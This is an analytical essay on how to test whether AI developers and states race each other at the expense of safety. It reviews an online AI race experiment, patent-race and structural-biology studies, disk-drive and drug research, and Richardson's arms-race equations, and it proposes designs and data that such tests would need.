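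These ratios apply when the participant's own last move was Safe and the two were about level. If that move was Unsafe, the first version implies a ratio of about 2.8, although the difference between the two situations could be due to chance.

The registered plan specified a different regression, which gives a weaker result, with a coefficient of 0.282 (an odds ratio of 1.3) and a p-value of 0.057. This regression gives every pair its own baseline, so it doesn't count two people as reacting to each other just because both play Unsafe most of the time. It may also hide some real reactions, since an early exchange of Unsafe moves could have raised the pair's baseline. The evidence that participants followed their opponents is fairly good, but the size of the effect depends on which regression is used.

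It is also unclear how much the race contributed to this behaviour. Copying an opponent's last move is common in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments, where two people repeatedly choose whether to cooperate and there is no finishing line. Fernández Domingos and Han interpret their result as an example of this habit. They would have needed a version of the experiment without the prize to find out whether the race strengthened the habit.

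### Falling behind

The effect of race position is much less stable. In the simpler regressions, participants who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, but not significantly. In the full regressions, they chose it less often, but only for some histories. The table uses the version that best supports the paper's title and shows how being one step behind, instead of level, changes the odds of an Unsafe choice.

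| Previous round | Odds of Unsafe when one step behind |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | × 1.34 |
| Participant Safe, opponent Unsafe | × 1.08 |
| Participant Unsafe, opponent Safe | × 0.84 |
| Both chose Unsafe | × 0.81 |

Only the figure in the top row has a published significance test. Its p-value is 0.048, which rises to 0.113 when the regression leaves out the first-round choice. Participants who had just played Unsafe were, if anything, less likely to repeat it when they were behind. These estimates don't establish that falling behind drives unsafe development.

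They may also understate the effect because participants created their own positions. A lead in this game is half the difference between the two players' numbers of Unsafe moves. Suppose one participant chooses Unsafe 80 percent of the time by temperament and the other 40 percent, and neither reacts to anything. After five rounds, they will typically have made four and two Unsafe moves, which puts the bolder one a full step ahead. Players who are ahead would then take more risks in the data, and this pattern could hide a real fear of falling behind. Controlling for the first-round choice removes only some of this bias, and removing all of it would require the experimenter to assign leads at random.

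### What stayed fixed

Every participant had one rival and competed for the same prize. Because nobody played without competition, the experiment can't show that competition makes people take more risks. Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier tournament experiments in which people often took more risks when their chance of winning was low or when the winner took nearly everything. Those results make an effect of competition plausible in the AI race experiment.

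The moves also tie speed to safety, although real developers can change one without the other. An experiment with only two moves can't distinguish a participant who wanted to go faster from one who cared less about safety.

Players in the experiment also bore all the risk from their own Unsafe moves, while the race models mostly concern harm to everyone. Gan uses the term "hazard externality" for the part of the danger that a developer creates but doesn't bear. Suppose an Unsafe move adds 5 percentage points to the chance that both players lose 50 units. The expected damage is 5 units, but the player who makes the move bears only 2.5. Shared harm could therefore make Unsafe play more attractive than it was in the experiment.

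It would also prevent participants from avoiding the setback by losing. Under the 90 percent maximum, a participant facing an Unsafe opponent could do this by staying half a step behind, because losers faced no risk. In a race that ends in a shared catastrophe, coming second would not protect the loser.

### Followers in patent races

In patent-race experiments, people respond differently to falling behind. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, had 94 participants play 470 two-player races in a Montreal laboratory. In each round, players invested in zero, one or two points, at a cost of 0, 0.2 or 0.8 units. If both invested, each gained an extra point from the other's research. The first to reach 16 points won 20 units. Kassab and Xie gave some players a starting lead of two or four points, and had participants play as both the leader and the follower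 over the session.

Players who started ahead won about 95 percent of the time. In the longer races, players invested an average of 1.65 points when tied at the start of a round, 1.47 when ahead and 0.84 when behind. The order was the same in the shorter races. Players' earlier choices influenced their positions in later rounds, so only the starting lead was experimentally assigned.

Followers in this experiment slowed down, whereas the AI race paper reports that followers took more risks. The rules can explain much of the difference. In a patent race, players pay for their effort whether they win or lose, so someone who expects to lose saves money by reducing effort. In the AI race, Unsafe moves cost nothing at the time and only winners could suffer a setback, so someone who expected to lose had no reason to be careful. Real developers both pay for their effort and risk setbacks, so a company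 that has fallen behind might invest less in computing power and still cut its testing.

Results vary even among patent-race experiments. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested a model in which leaders should invest more than followers. Leaders did so only when the follower was far behind. Tied players invested more as they neared the finish, but so did players in general, so the increase may have had little to do with the tie. Zizzo concluded that the experiment gave the theory only limited support.

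Kassab and Xie also describe two experiments that bear on gaps in the AI race study. Aghion and colleagues (2018) did vary the strength of competition. When they increased it, players who were neck and neck invested more in research and those who lagged invested less. Silipo (2005) let players choose between cooperating and working independently. Evenly matched players were more likely to cooperate at the start, but they stopped cooperating as they neared the finish. If developers behaved this way, an agreement to slow down would be easiest to reach early and hardest to keep near the finish, when it mattered most. None of these experiments included a safety choice.

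### Simulation games

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which teams act as governments and technology companies over several decades of AI development. According to *Intelligence Rising*, a page from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), the players are present and future decision-makers. They take roles such as elected officials, their AI advisers and chief executives. These players resemble real decision-makers much more closely than online volunteers do. They can also negotiate, form alliances and think of moves that the experimenters didn't list in advance.

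*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on facilitators' experience of overseeing 43 games in four years. It reports that races were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial to reducing catastrophic risks. Axios wrote in *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition.

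Players' behavior in this game can show how a race might unfold, but not whether one is under way. The game is a training exercise meant to let players experience the dangers of a highly competitive environment, so its rules already include much of what would have to be proved to support a race hypothesis. The findings also come from a structured elicitation of three senior facilitators' views, with no comparison group of games in which the race was weaker, and facilitators may remember the dramatic games best.

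The games could still produce better evidence with little extra work. Axios describes players sitting around a table with cards and dice. If a dice roll determines whether a research project succeeds, it also assigns leads at random. Facilitators could write down each roll and the safety decisions that followed, then compare teams that had a lucky roll with similar teams that didn't. They would need to record every game in the same way, and 43 games would be only a small sample.

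### From paid participants to companies

In the AI race experiment, a setback cost the winner only about £2, and the session lasted around 20 minutes. A company's leaders may be risking its survival, their reputations and other people's lives. Larger stakes could make them more careful, but they also make losing to a rival more painful, so it isn't obvious whether leaders would take more or less risk than the participants did.

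Experience also matters. Kassab and Xie's participants played ten races each, and their behaviour moved closer to the theoretical prediction in the second half of the session. Fernández Domingos and Han's participants played only one race. Executives who have been through dozens of launches may respond to a rival differently from someone facing the problem for the first time.

Participants also decided alone, whereas in a company a safety team can object, a board can ask for a delay, and investors can demand a faster launch. A regulator can also punish carelessness whether or not the company wins, so the loser would no longer be immune from setbacks. Researchers could test these influences by having participants play in teams of three, paying one member for winning, one for avoiding setbacks, and one for the average of the two.

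The biggest obstacle to applying the experiment to AI developers concerns its best-supported finding. Participants responded to an Unsafe move they had just seen on screen, along with the opponent's exact level of risk. Developers can see that a rival has launched a model, but usually not which tests it skipped. The experiment may therefore better describe how companies would react to a leak or an admission about a rival's safety than to an ordinary launch. Researchers could check this by showing some participants only the opponent's progress, updated every second or third round, so that individual safety choices are harder to infer.

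The general tendency to take risks when rivals do seems most likely to carry over outside the experiments. The odds ratio of 1.8 or 1.9 comes from one set of payoffs, so it shouldn't be used in a forecast about OpenAI or Google.

### A design with random rivals and random leads

A modest extension of the AI race experiment could test the two claims it leaves open. A visible lottery would assign participants to one of four groups: no rival, a rival level with them, a rival two steps behind, or a rival two steps ahead. A two-step gap is serious but recoverable, because a follower who always plays Unsafe needs four rounds to catch an opponent who always plays Safe. Because everyone can see that the lead came from a lottery, it carries no information about who is bolder or more skilful.

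Participants without a rival would receive a fixed 50 units, the amount each of two evenly matched players can expect from competing for 100. Suppose Safe pays 1 unit a round, Unsafe pays 2, and the maximum risk is 60 percent. Over nine rounds, playing Safe throughout earns 59 units, including the fixed 50. Playing Unsafe once raises the total to 60 but adds a 6.7 percent risk of losing everything, so the expected total falls to 56. A participant who cares only about expected earnings should therefore never play Unsafe. If people without a rival still chose it half the time, competition would explain little of the Unsafe play in the original experiment, much of which would come from curiosity or confusion.

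The main outcome should be the first-round choice, because nobody has yet seen a rival move. The members of a pair are therefore still independent, and their positions are still those the lottery assigned. Detecting a rise in Unsafe choices from 55 to 65 percent with 80 percent power would take about 370 participants per group, or roughly 1,480 in total. Participants in the original study received £2 plus a bonus of up to £5, so payments at the same rates would total at most about £10,400 before the recruitment platform's fees.

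First-round choices can't show how people respond to a rival's moves. To test this, another group could play against the recorded moves of an earlier participant, drawn at random and openly described as a recording. The recording can't react, so any causal link between its Unsafe moves and the participant's next choice must run from the recording to the participant. But participants would have no reason to set a good example or to punish, and those motives might matter a great deal between real companies.

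Two more changes would bring the design closer to the race models. Participants could divide a budget between speed, safety and savings instead of pressing a Safe or Unsafe button, so that hurrying would no longer mean taking less care. The lottery could also determine whether a setback affects only the winner or both players. If a rival raised spending on speed but left spending on safety unchanged, the result would support one race hypothesis and count against the other.

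## Methods from patent, scientific and arms races

Scientists, drug companies and governments have raced their rivals for decades, and some left good records. Researchers have used those records to test whether competitors rush their work, match each other's spending or try harder when they fall behind. AI developers leave far fewer records, and the older methods show which ones are missing.

### Rushed work in structural biology

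Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, tested whether scientists do worse work when they fear that someone else will publish first. They studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. A team grows crystals of a protein, fires X-rays at them, and adjusts a computer model until it fits the pattern the X-rays produce. The team then deposits the model in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. Spending more time usually produces better crystals and a better fit, but it gives a rival the chance to publish first.

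Hill and Stein couldn't observe how much competition each team expected, so they used the importance of the protein as a proxy. They estimated importance by predicting how highly each paper would rank for citations in its first three years, using only facts that scientists could have known before starting work. These included the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. The predictions explained about 18 percent of the variation in actual rankings.

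They measured speed as the time from the X-ray session to the deposit, which leaves out growing the crystals, often the slowest step. Their quality index combines three scores: how much detail the X-ray data contain, how well the model predicts data the team set aside, and how many of its chemical bonds have implausible angles. The archive calculates or checks every score itself, so the scientists can't inflate them.

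Important proteins attracted more competition. Hill and Stein counted a race whenever a losing team had already deposited its structure by the time the winner's became public. Proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted importance were 3.8 percentage points more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th, where the rate was about 6 percent. Teams also finished structures of the important proteins about two and a half months sooner, and those structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

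Important proteins may be harder to solve, which could also explain the quality gap. Controlling for protein size greatly improved the predictions of quality but reduced the estimated effect by only about 10 percent. To check whether the gap arose because careless scientists chose important proteins, Hill and Stein compared each lead scientist's important projects with the same person's less important ones. The quality gap was still about 0.5 standard deviations, though the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant.

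Their best comparison uses structural genomics consortia, publicly funded groups whose mission was to solve the structures of many different kinds of protein. The consortia published only 19 percent of their structures in papers, compared with 83 percent for other scientists, so they had less reason to fear being second. If quality falls with importance only because important proteins are harder to solve, it should fall in the consortia too. The table multiplies the published slopes by the 32-point gap in predicted citation rank between the high and low groups.

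| Change from low to high importance | Other scientists | Consortia | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | −2.5 months | +1.8 months | −4.3 months |
| Quality, in standard deviations | −0.65 | −0.26 | −0.39 |

Consortia spent more time on important proteins than on less important ones, while other scientists spent less. On average, though, the consortia finished more than a year sooner, because they often didn't write a paper. A simple comparison of average speed would have wrongly suggested that competition slows scientists down. Hill and Stein instead compare how each group's behaviour changes with a protein's importance.

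Even in the consortia, quality was lower for more important proteins. The consortia may have cared somewhat about being first, in which case the last column understates the effect of competition. Or important proteins may be harder for reasons other than size. The subtraction removes this extra difficulty only if it rises with importance equally in both groups. It may not, because consortia chose smaller and less studied proteins, but controlling for size barely changed the difference.

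Structures that turned out to be in a race were not noticeably worse than others. This is consistent with the main result, because scientists respond to the rivals they expect, and many don't know whether they have one. To approximate expected competition, Hill and Stein compared human proteins with others, since human proteins are 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, probably because of their medical uses. Structures of human proteins were about 0.2 standard deviations lower in quality. We can attribute this gap to competition only if human proteins don't differ in some other way that affects quality.

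Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with 309 structural biologists. They told some to imagine that a rival was almost certainly working on the same project, and others that almost certainly no rival was. The first group expected to finish in 11 months and the second in 17. But the score for planned quality checks, such as repeating key experiments, was only 3.4 percent lower in the first group. Scientists may plan more care than they actually take, or they may save most of the time in other ways. The result suggests that a large gain in speed does not necessarily mean a large loss of care.

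Teams can rush even when the prize is not enormous. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), Hill and Stein found that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish it, although the winners received more attention.

### Copying the design in AI

The protein study works because it has thousands of comparable projects, an objective score for the quality of each, and a group with less reason to hurry. It also has a measure of importance that researchers could not manipulate, which is whether a protein comes from a human or a mouse. A researcher could rank AI models by expected revenue, or compare flagships with minor models, but developers choose which model will be the flagship. They also give it their greatest capabilities, which may make it harder to test and more dangerous, so differences in difficulty would be a much bigger problem than they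 are with proteins.

There are also too few models. Suppose a researcher divides them into four equal groups: important and unimportant models from competitive and less competitive developers. Detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations with 80 percent power would take about 196 models in each group, or 784 in total. Hill and Stein's protein study, which found a difference of that size, had 20,434 structures.

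A less competitive comparison group is also hard to find. Universities and public laboratories train models without needing to beat a rival to market, but they don't train frontier models. Their models pose different risks, and their testing budgets are much smaller. The consortia, by contrast, solved the same kind of structure with the same methods as everyone else.

The quality score is the easiest part to imitate. In 2014, the Protein Data Bank ran its new checks on every structure in the archive. An AI institute could likewise run one set of safety tests on all past models that are still available, so it wouldn't have to rely on what each developer chose to report. It would need to keep changes to the tests from distorting old models' scores, and new models might have seen the questions in training. The results would measure how safe a model is, which depends on its capabilities as well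 as the developer's care.

The survey experiment would need no company records. Researchers could ask AI engineers how long they would test a model, and randomly vary whether the scenario includes a rival about to launch a similar one. Only about one in ten of the biologists contacted for the original survey responded, and AI staff might be even more reluctant. Those who did respond might give the answers that their employer, or its critics, would want.

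### Shared opportunities in drug research

In *Racing to Invest?*, Cockburn and Henderson set out to test the theory that a winner-take-all prize traps companies in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each invests more because the others do. Ten large pharmaceutical companies gave them internal data on individual research programmes, which researchers on AI lack for AI companies.

If companies matched each other's investments, their spending in a field should rise and fall together even after removing the effects of events that influenced them all. Cockburn and Henderson removed these effects for drug companies and found only a weak correlation. Much of what looks like one drug company chasing another may therefore come from both pursuing the same scientific opportunity.

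Cockburn and Henderson also examined how rivals' success affected the productivity of a company's own research. In a winner-take-all race, a rival's discovery should make that research less productive because it leaves less to find. If a field contains ten promising drugs and a rival patents one, only nine are left. But companies can also learn where to look from a rival's discovery. Rivals' results and a company's own productivity rose together, which they interpreted as evidence that companies learned from each other. A scientific advance that helped every company at once could produce the same correlation.

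The study counts against simple matching but cautions that it can't rule out strategic behaviour. In theory, companies can respond to rivals in many ways. If five companies each raise their investment by 3 units after a rival's advance and five others cut theirs by 3, the average response is zero even though all ten have reacted. As in difference-in-differences, removing movements that the companies share can also remove a reaction they share.

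For AI, the equivalent data would be each developer's monthly computing use and staffing for each research project, including failed ones. The breakdown by project would be particularly useful for separating responses to a rival from a general investment boom. Suppose a rival makes an advance in coding, and a developer then increases computing power for its coding research by 20 percent and for its video research by 5 percent. A boom might explain a 5 percent increase in both, but it would not easily explain the additional 15 points in coding. Even then, the developer might be copying a method that works rather than racing.

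Developers would probably not hand such records to one another or publish them. They might give them to a trusted outsider who released only the statistical results, as the pharmaceutical companies in effect did. No comparable dataset exists for frontier developers.

### Who moves next

Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, compared companies by their technological positions instead of their budgets. He studied makers of computer disk drives, where it was easier than in most industries to tell who was ahead. Companies that trailed the leader innovated more. This fits a model by the economist Jennifer Reinganum, in which the leader has less to gain from the next innovation because it would partly replace the product the leader already sells.

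Lerner controlled for three other explanations. Technological opportunity could make progress easier for some companies than for others. A shortage of finance could stop a company innovating even if it wanted to catch up. Turnover could raise the measured rate of innovation among trailing companies, because weak companies leave the industry. If three of ten trailing companies innovate and five of the other seven go bankrupt, the rate among the survivors is three in five instead of three in ten.

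The pattern was weaker where strategic motives should matter less, such as when companies made drives for their own use. That supports the racing explanation, since a general tendency for trailing companies to catch up should have appeared there too. But a leader can also hesitate because it is reluctant to replace products it already sells. Igami (2013) modelled the decisions of disk-drive makers between 1981 and 1998 and found that established companies moved later than new entrants, even though they had strong reasons to move first and could do so more cheaply. This reluctance accounted for at least 51 percent of the gap in timing.

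Lerner's method is the easiest of the older ones to apply to AI, because test scores and release dates are public. But a finding that developers launch more often when they are behind could easily come from the product cycle. Suppose developers A and B each launch every 90 days, B launches 45 days after A, and every new model is better than all earlier ones. The developer that is behind then makes every launch, even though neither reacts to the other. A useful test would compare developers at the same point in their own product cycles to see whether those further behind launched sooner.

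Even that test would miss any stronger models that developers hadn't released. Igami's alternative would also require sales data for each model, to show how much a developer would lose by replacing its own product. In the Montreal laboratory's patent-race experiments, followers invested less than leaders, which is another reason not to assume that Lerner's pattern carries over.

### Near ties between patent applicants

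Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both submitted filings for the telephone to the US patent office on the same day in 1876, and Bell received the patent. Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, searched the office's records for modern races like this one.

Their method relies on the patent office keeping most applications private for 18 months, so a second company can apply for the same invention without knowing that it has lost. An examiner later rejects the overlapping claims as not new and cites the earlier application. Thompson and Kuhn call the two applications "patent twins" if they were filed close together. The filing dates are essential because an examiner can also reject a claim over a much older patent. The founder of GoPro, for instance, lost claims on a camera harness in 2005 because of a patent granted in 1982, too long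 before to indicate a race.

By this measure, 10 to 11 percent of patents were in a race. The figure leaves out races in which one company dropped out before applying. It may also include patents from companies that weren't racing, since two companies unaware of each other can reach the same invention by following the same scientific advance.

Thompson and Kuhn then compared companies that filed just before a rival with those that filed just after. If the order of two nearly simultaneous filings is close to random, the losers show what would have happened to the winners had they lost. Winners were 11 percent more likely to do related research afterwards, and did 14 percent more of it in total. MIT Sloan reports that losers were almost three times as likely to abandon their invention. But winning one race had no detectable effect on a company's overall research spending or profits, because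 large companies win and lose many races at once.

*Beyond the finish line*, a newer study of simultaneous applications, finds instead that leading technology companies innovated more after losing a patent race than after winning one. It attributes this to the pressure managers feel to make up for the loss. The effect was stronger where more shareholders had short horizons and where the chief executive had less protection from them. This result and the earlier one can both be right if a company abandons the project it lost and starts several others. But the two studies measure different things in different samples, so it would be premature to conclude that losing generally makes companies work harder.

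Both studies compare winners with losers after the contest is over. Because both companies in each pair were competing, neither study shows whether they would have worked more slowly without a rival. In AI, the design could show how a developer responds to narrowly missing first place, which is part of the race hypothesis, but not whether expecting a race had made it hurry beforehand.

A researcher might compare pairs of developers that reached the same test score within days of each other. There are few such pairs, and no equivalent of a patent office determines whether two AI models are the same invention. The order may not be random either, because a developer that knows a rival's launch date can choose to go first. Patent applicants have much less chance to do that, since they can't see each other's filings. An AI developer that loses by two days gets less attention but keeps the legal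 right to sell its model.

### Richardson's arms-race equations

Countries don't apply for patents on their armies, but they do publish budgets. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and pacifist, used military spending to describe how two states might arm against each other. In a simple yearly form, his equations are

Δx = k·y − a·x + g
Δy = l·x − b·y + h

Here x and y are the two countries' military budgets, and Δ means the change over the next year. The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each country responds to the other's spending, while a and b measure how much the cost of each country's own arms restrains it. The terms g and h represent grievances or ambitions that would lead each country to arm even if the other had no weapons.

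Suppose country A spends 100 and country B spends 120, with k and l both at 0.2, a and b at 0.1, and g and h at 5. A's budget changes by 0.2 × 120 − 0.1 × 100 + 5 = 19, and B's by 0.2 × 100 − 0.1 × 120 + 5 = 13. The next year they spend 119 and 133. Each increase gives the other country a reason to spend more, and because k × l is larger than a × b, spending never levels off.

But A's budget would also rise by 19 if A ignored B completely. If k is zero and g is 29, perhaps because of a powerful arms industry, the sum is 0 − 10 + 29 = 19. Separating the two explanations would require several years of data in which B's spending changes for reasons unrelated to A.

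Richardson's evidence came from the years before the First World War. The combined military budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary rose from £199.2 million in 1909 to £204.8 million in 1910, £214.9 million in 1911, £238.7 million in 1912 and £289.0 million in 1913. He plotted each annual increase against the average of the two years' totals. The four points lie almost exactly on a straight line with a slope of 0.73, which looks like impressive support for the theory.

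If the two alliances have the same coefficients, adding the equations shows that this slope equals k − a. A value of 0.73 could mean that k was 0.9 and a was 0.17, so each alliance reacted strongly to the other. It could equally mean that k was zero and a was −0.73, so each alliance's spending grew faster the higher it already was. Both cases predict the same combined spending, so more points on the line would not distinguish them.

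Separate budgets for each country help, but they can still rise together for decades without either country reacting to the other. If one budget grows by 5 percent a year and the other by 7 percent, the correlation between them over 20 years is above 0.99. Both budgets may be rising with economic growth or inflation, or because both countries are arming against a third. This is the common-shock problem again, and most budgets also trend upward.

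### What later tests found

Much of a military budget depends on the previous one, because governments have already hired the soldiers and ordered the ships, and ministries usually begin negotiations from last year's figure. When political scientists allowed for this inertia, the apparent reaction to rivals often shrank. Hans Rattinger's *Armaments, Détente, and Bureaucracy* (1975), for instance, found that bureaucratic momentum explained more of the growth in European military budgets than reactions between NATO and the Warsaw Pact did. Economists have reported mutual reactions more often for India and Pakistan, while results for Greece and Turkey conflict.

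Military spending can show inertia even during an arms race. A government may order a fleet because a rival has built one and then pay for it over ten years. Nine of those ten budgets would look like inertia, although the order itself was a reaction to the rival. Researchers might do better to study new orders than total spending, although governments publish data on orders less consistently.

The data were also often bad. The Soviet Union's official defence budget was implausibly low, so researchers relied on American estimates. In 1976 the CIA raised its estimate of defence's share of Soviet national output from 6–8 percent to 11–13 percent, mainly because Soviet weapons cost more to produce than analysts had thought, not because analysts had discovered many more weapons. A researcher who joined the old and new estimates into one series would find a sudden Soviet build-up that never took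 place.

American officials in 1970 could react only to what they believed at the time, so a test of their behaviour should use the estimates they had then. A test that uses more accurate figures, revised later, may find no reaction even if officials responded to every estimate they saw.

### What states spend on AI

A Richardson model of AI would need an annual series for each state that is comparable between the two. Total public spending on AI is the natural candidate, but governments don't agree on what to include. If a drone programme spends mostly on metal and fuel and a little on software, one state might record all of it as AI spending and another none. Intelligence agencies also keep much of their spending secret.

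The division between public and private money is an even larger problem. A comparison of government budgets would leave out most of the American effort, including companies' huge investments in data centres. It would also miss some Chinese state support that lies outside ordinary budgets. Adding private investment would mix a state's choices with those of its companies.

Announcements exaggerate public spending. Suppose a government announces a fund of 100 billion but contributes only 20 billion itself, spread evenly over ten years. It spends 2 billion a year, but a tally of headlines would record 100 billion in the first year. If a city and a ministry both announce the same project, the tally would include it twice.

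Even accurate spending figures would not measure the same thing in both countries. Export controls make advanced chips scarcer and more expensive in China, so a given sum buys less computing power there. Chinese spending could then rise while capacity fell, and a researcher might mistake higher chip prices for greater effort. Salaries and electricity prices also differ between the two countries.

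The computing capacity each state controls would be a better measure of what it can do. But satellite images and electricity records show a data centre's size more readily than what its chips are used for, and a state may have access to private data centres it doesn't own. Text about the rivalry between the two governments is available for a longer period, but it measures what they say rather than what they can do.

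The series would also be short, with only nine annual observations if it ran from 2017, when China published its national AI plan, to 2025. With so few observations, even a simple correlation between two series would have to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant, before allowing for trends or each country's previous budget. Quarterly figures would add observations but little information, because governments usually set their budgets once a year.

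### The data each method would need

| Method | What it requires | What exists for AI | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill and Stein's comparison of important and unimportant projects | Thousands of projects, an independent quality score and a group with weaker incentives | Hundreds of models, some of which outsiders can still test | No less competitive group at the frontier, and developers choose which models are important |
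| Hill and Stein's survey experiment | A few hundred willing professionals | A large enough workforce | Low response rates, and answers may differ from behaviour |
| Cockburn and Henderson's comparison of research programmes | Internal spending and results from several companies | Occasional leaks and company-wide investment figures | Computing use and staffing for each project |
| Lerner's analysis of leaders and followers | Each company's position, its innovations, finances and exits | Test scores and release dates, with financial data for some companies | Unreleased models and sales of each product |
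| Thompson and Kuhn's near ties | Many pairs that reached the same result almost together, in an order close to random | A few launches within days of each other | An independent judge of what counts as the same result, and launch dates that rivals can't anticipate |
| Richardson's budget equations | Long, comparable spending series for each state | Government announcements, partial budgets and estimates of computing capacity | A common definition, actual spending and a separation of public from private effort |
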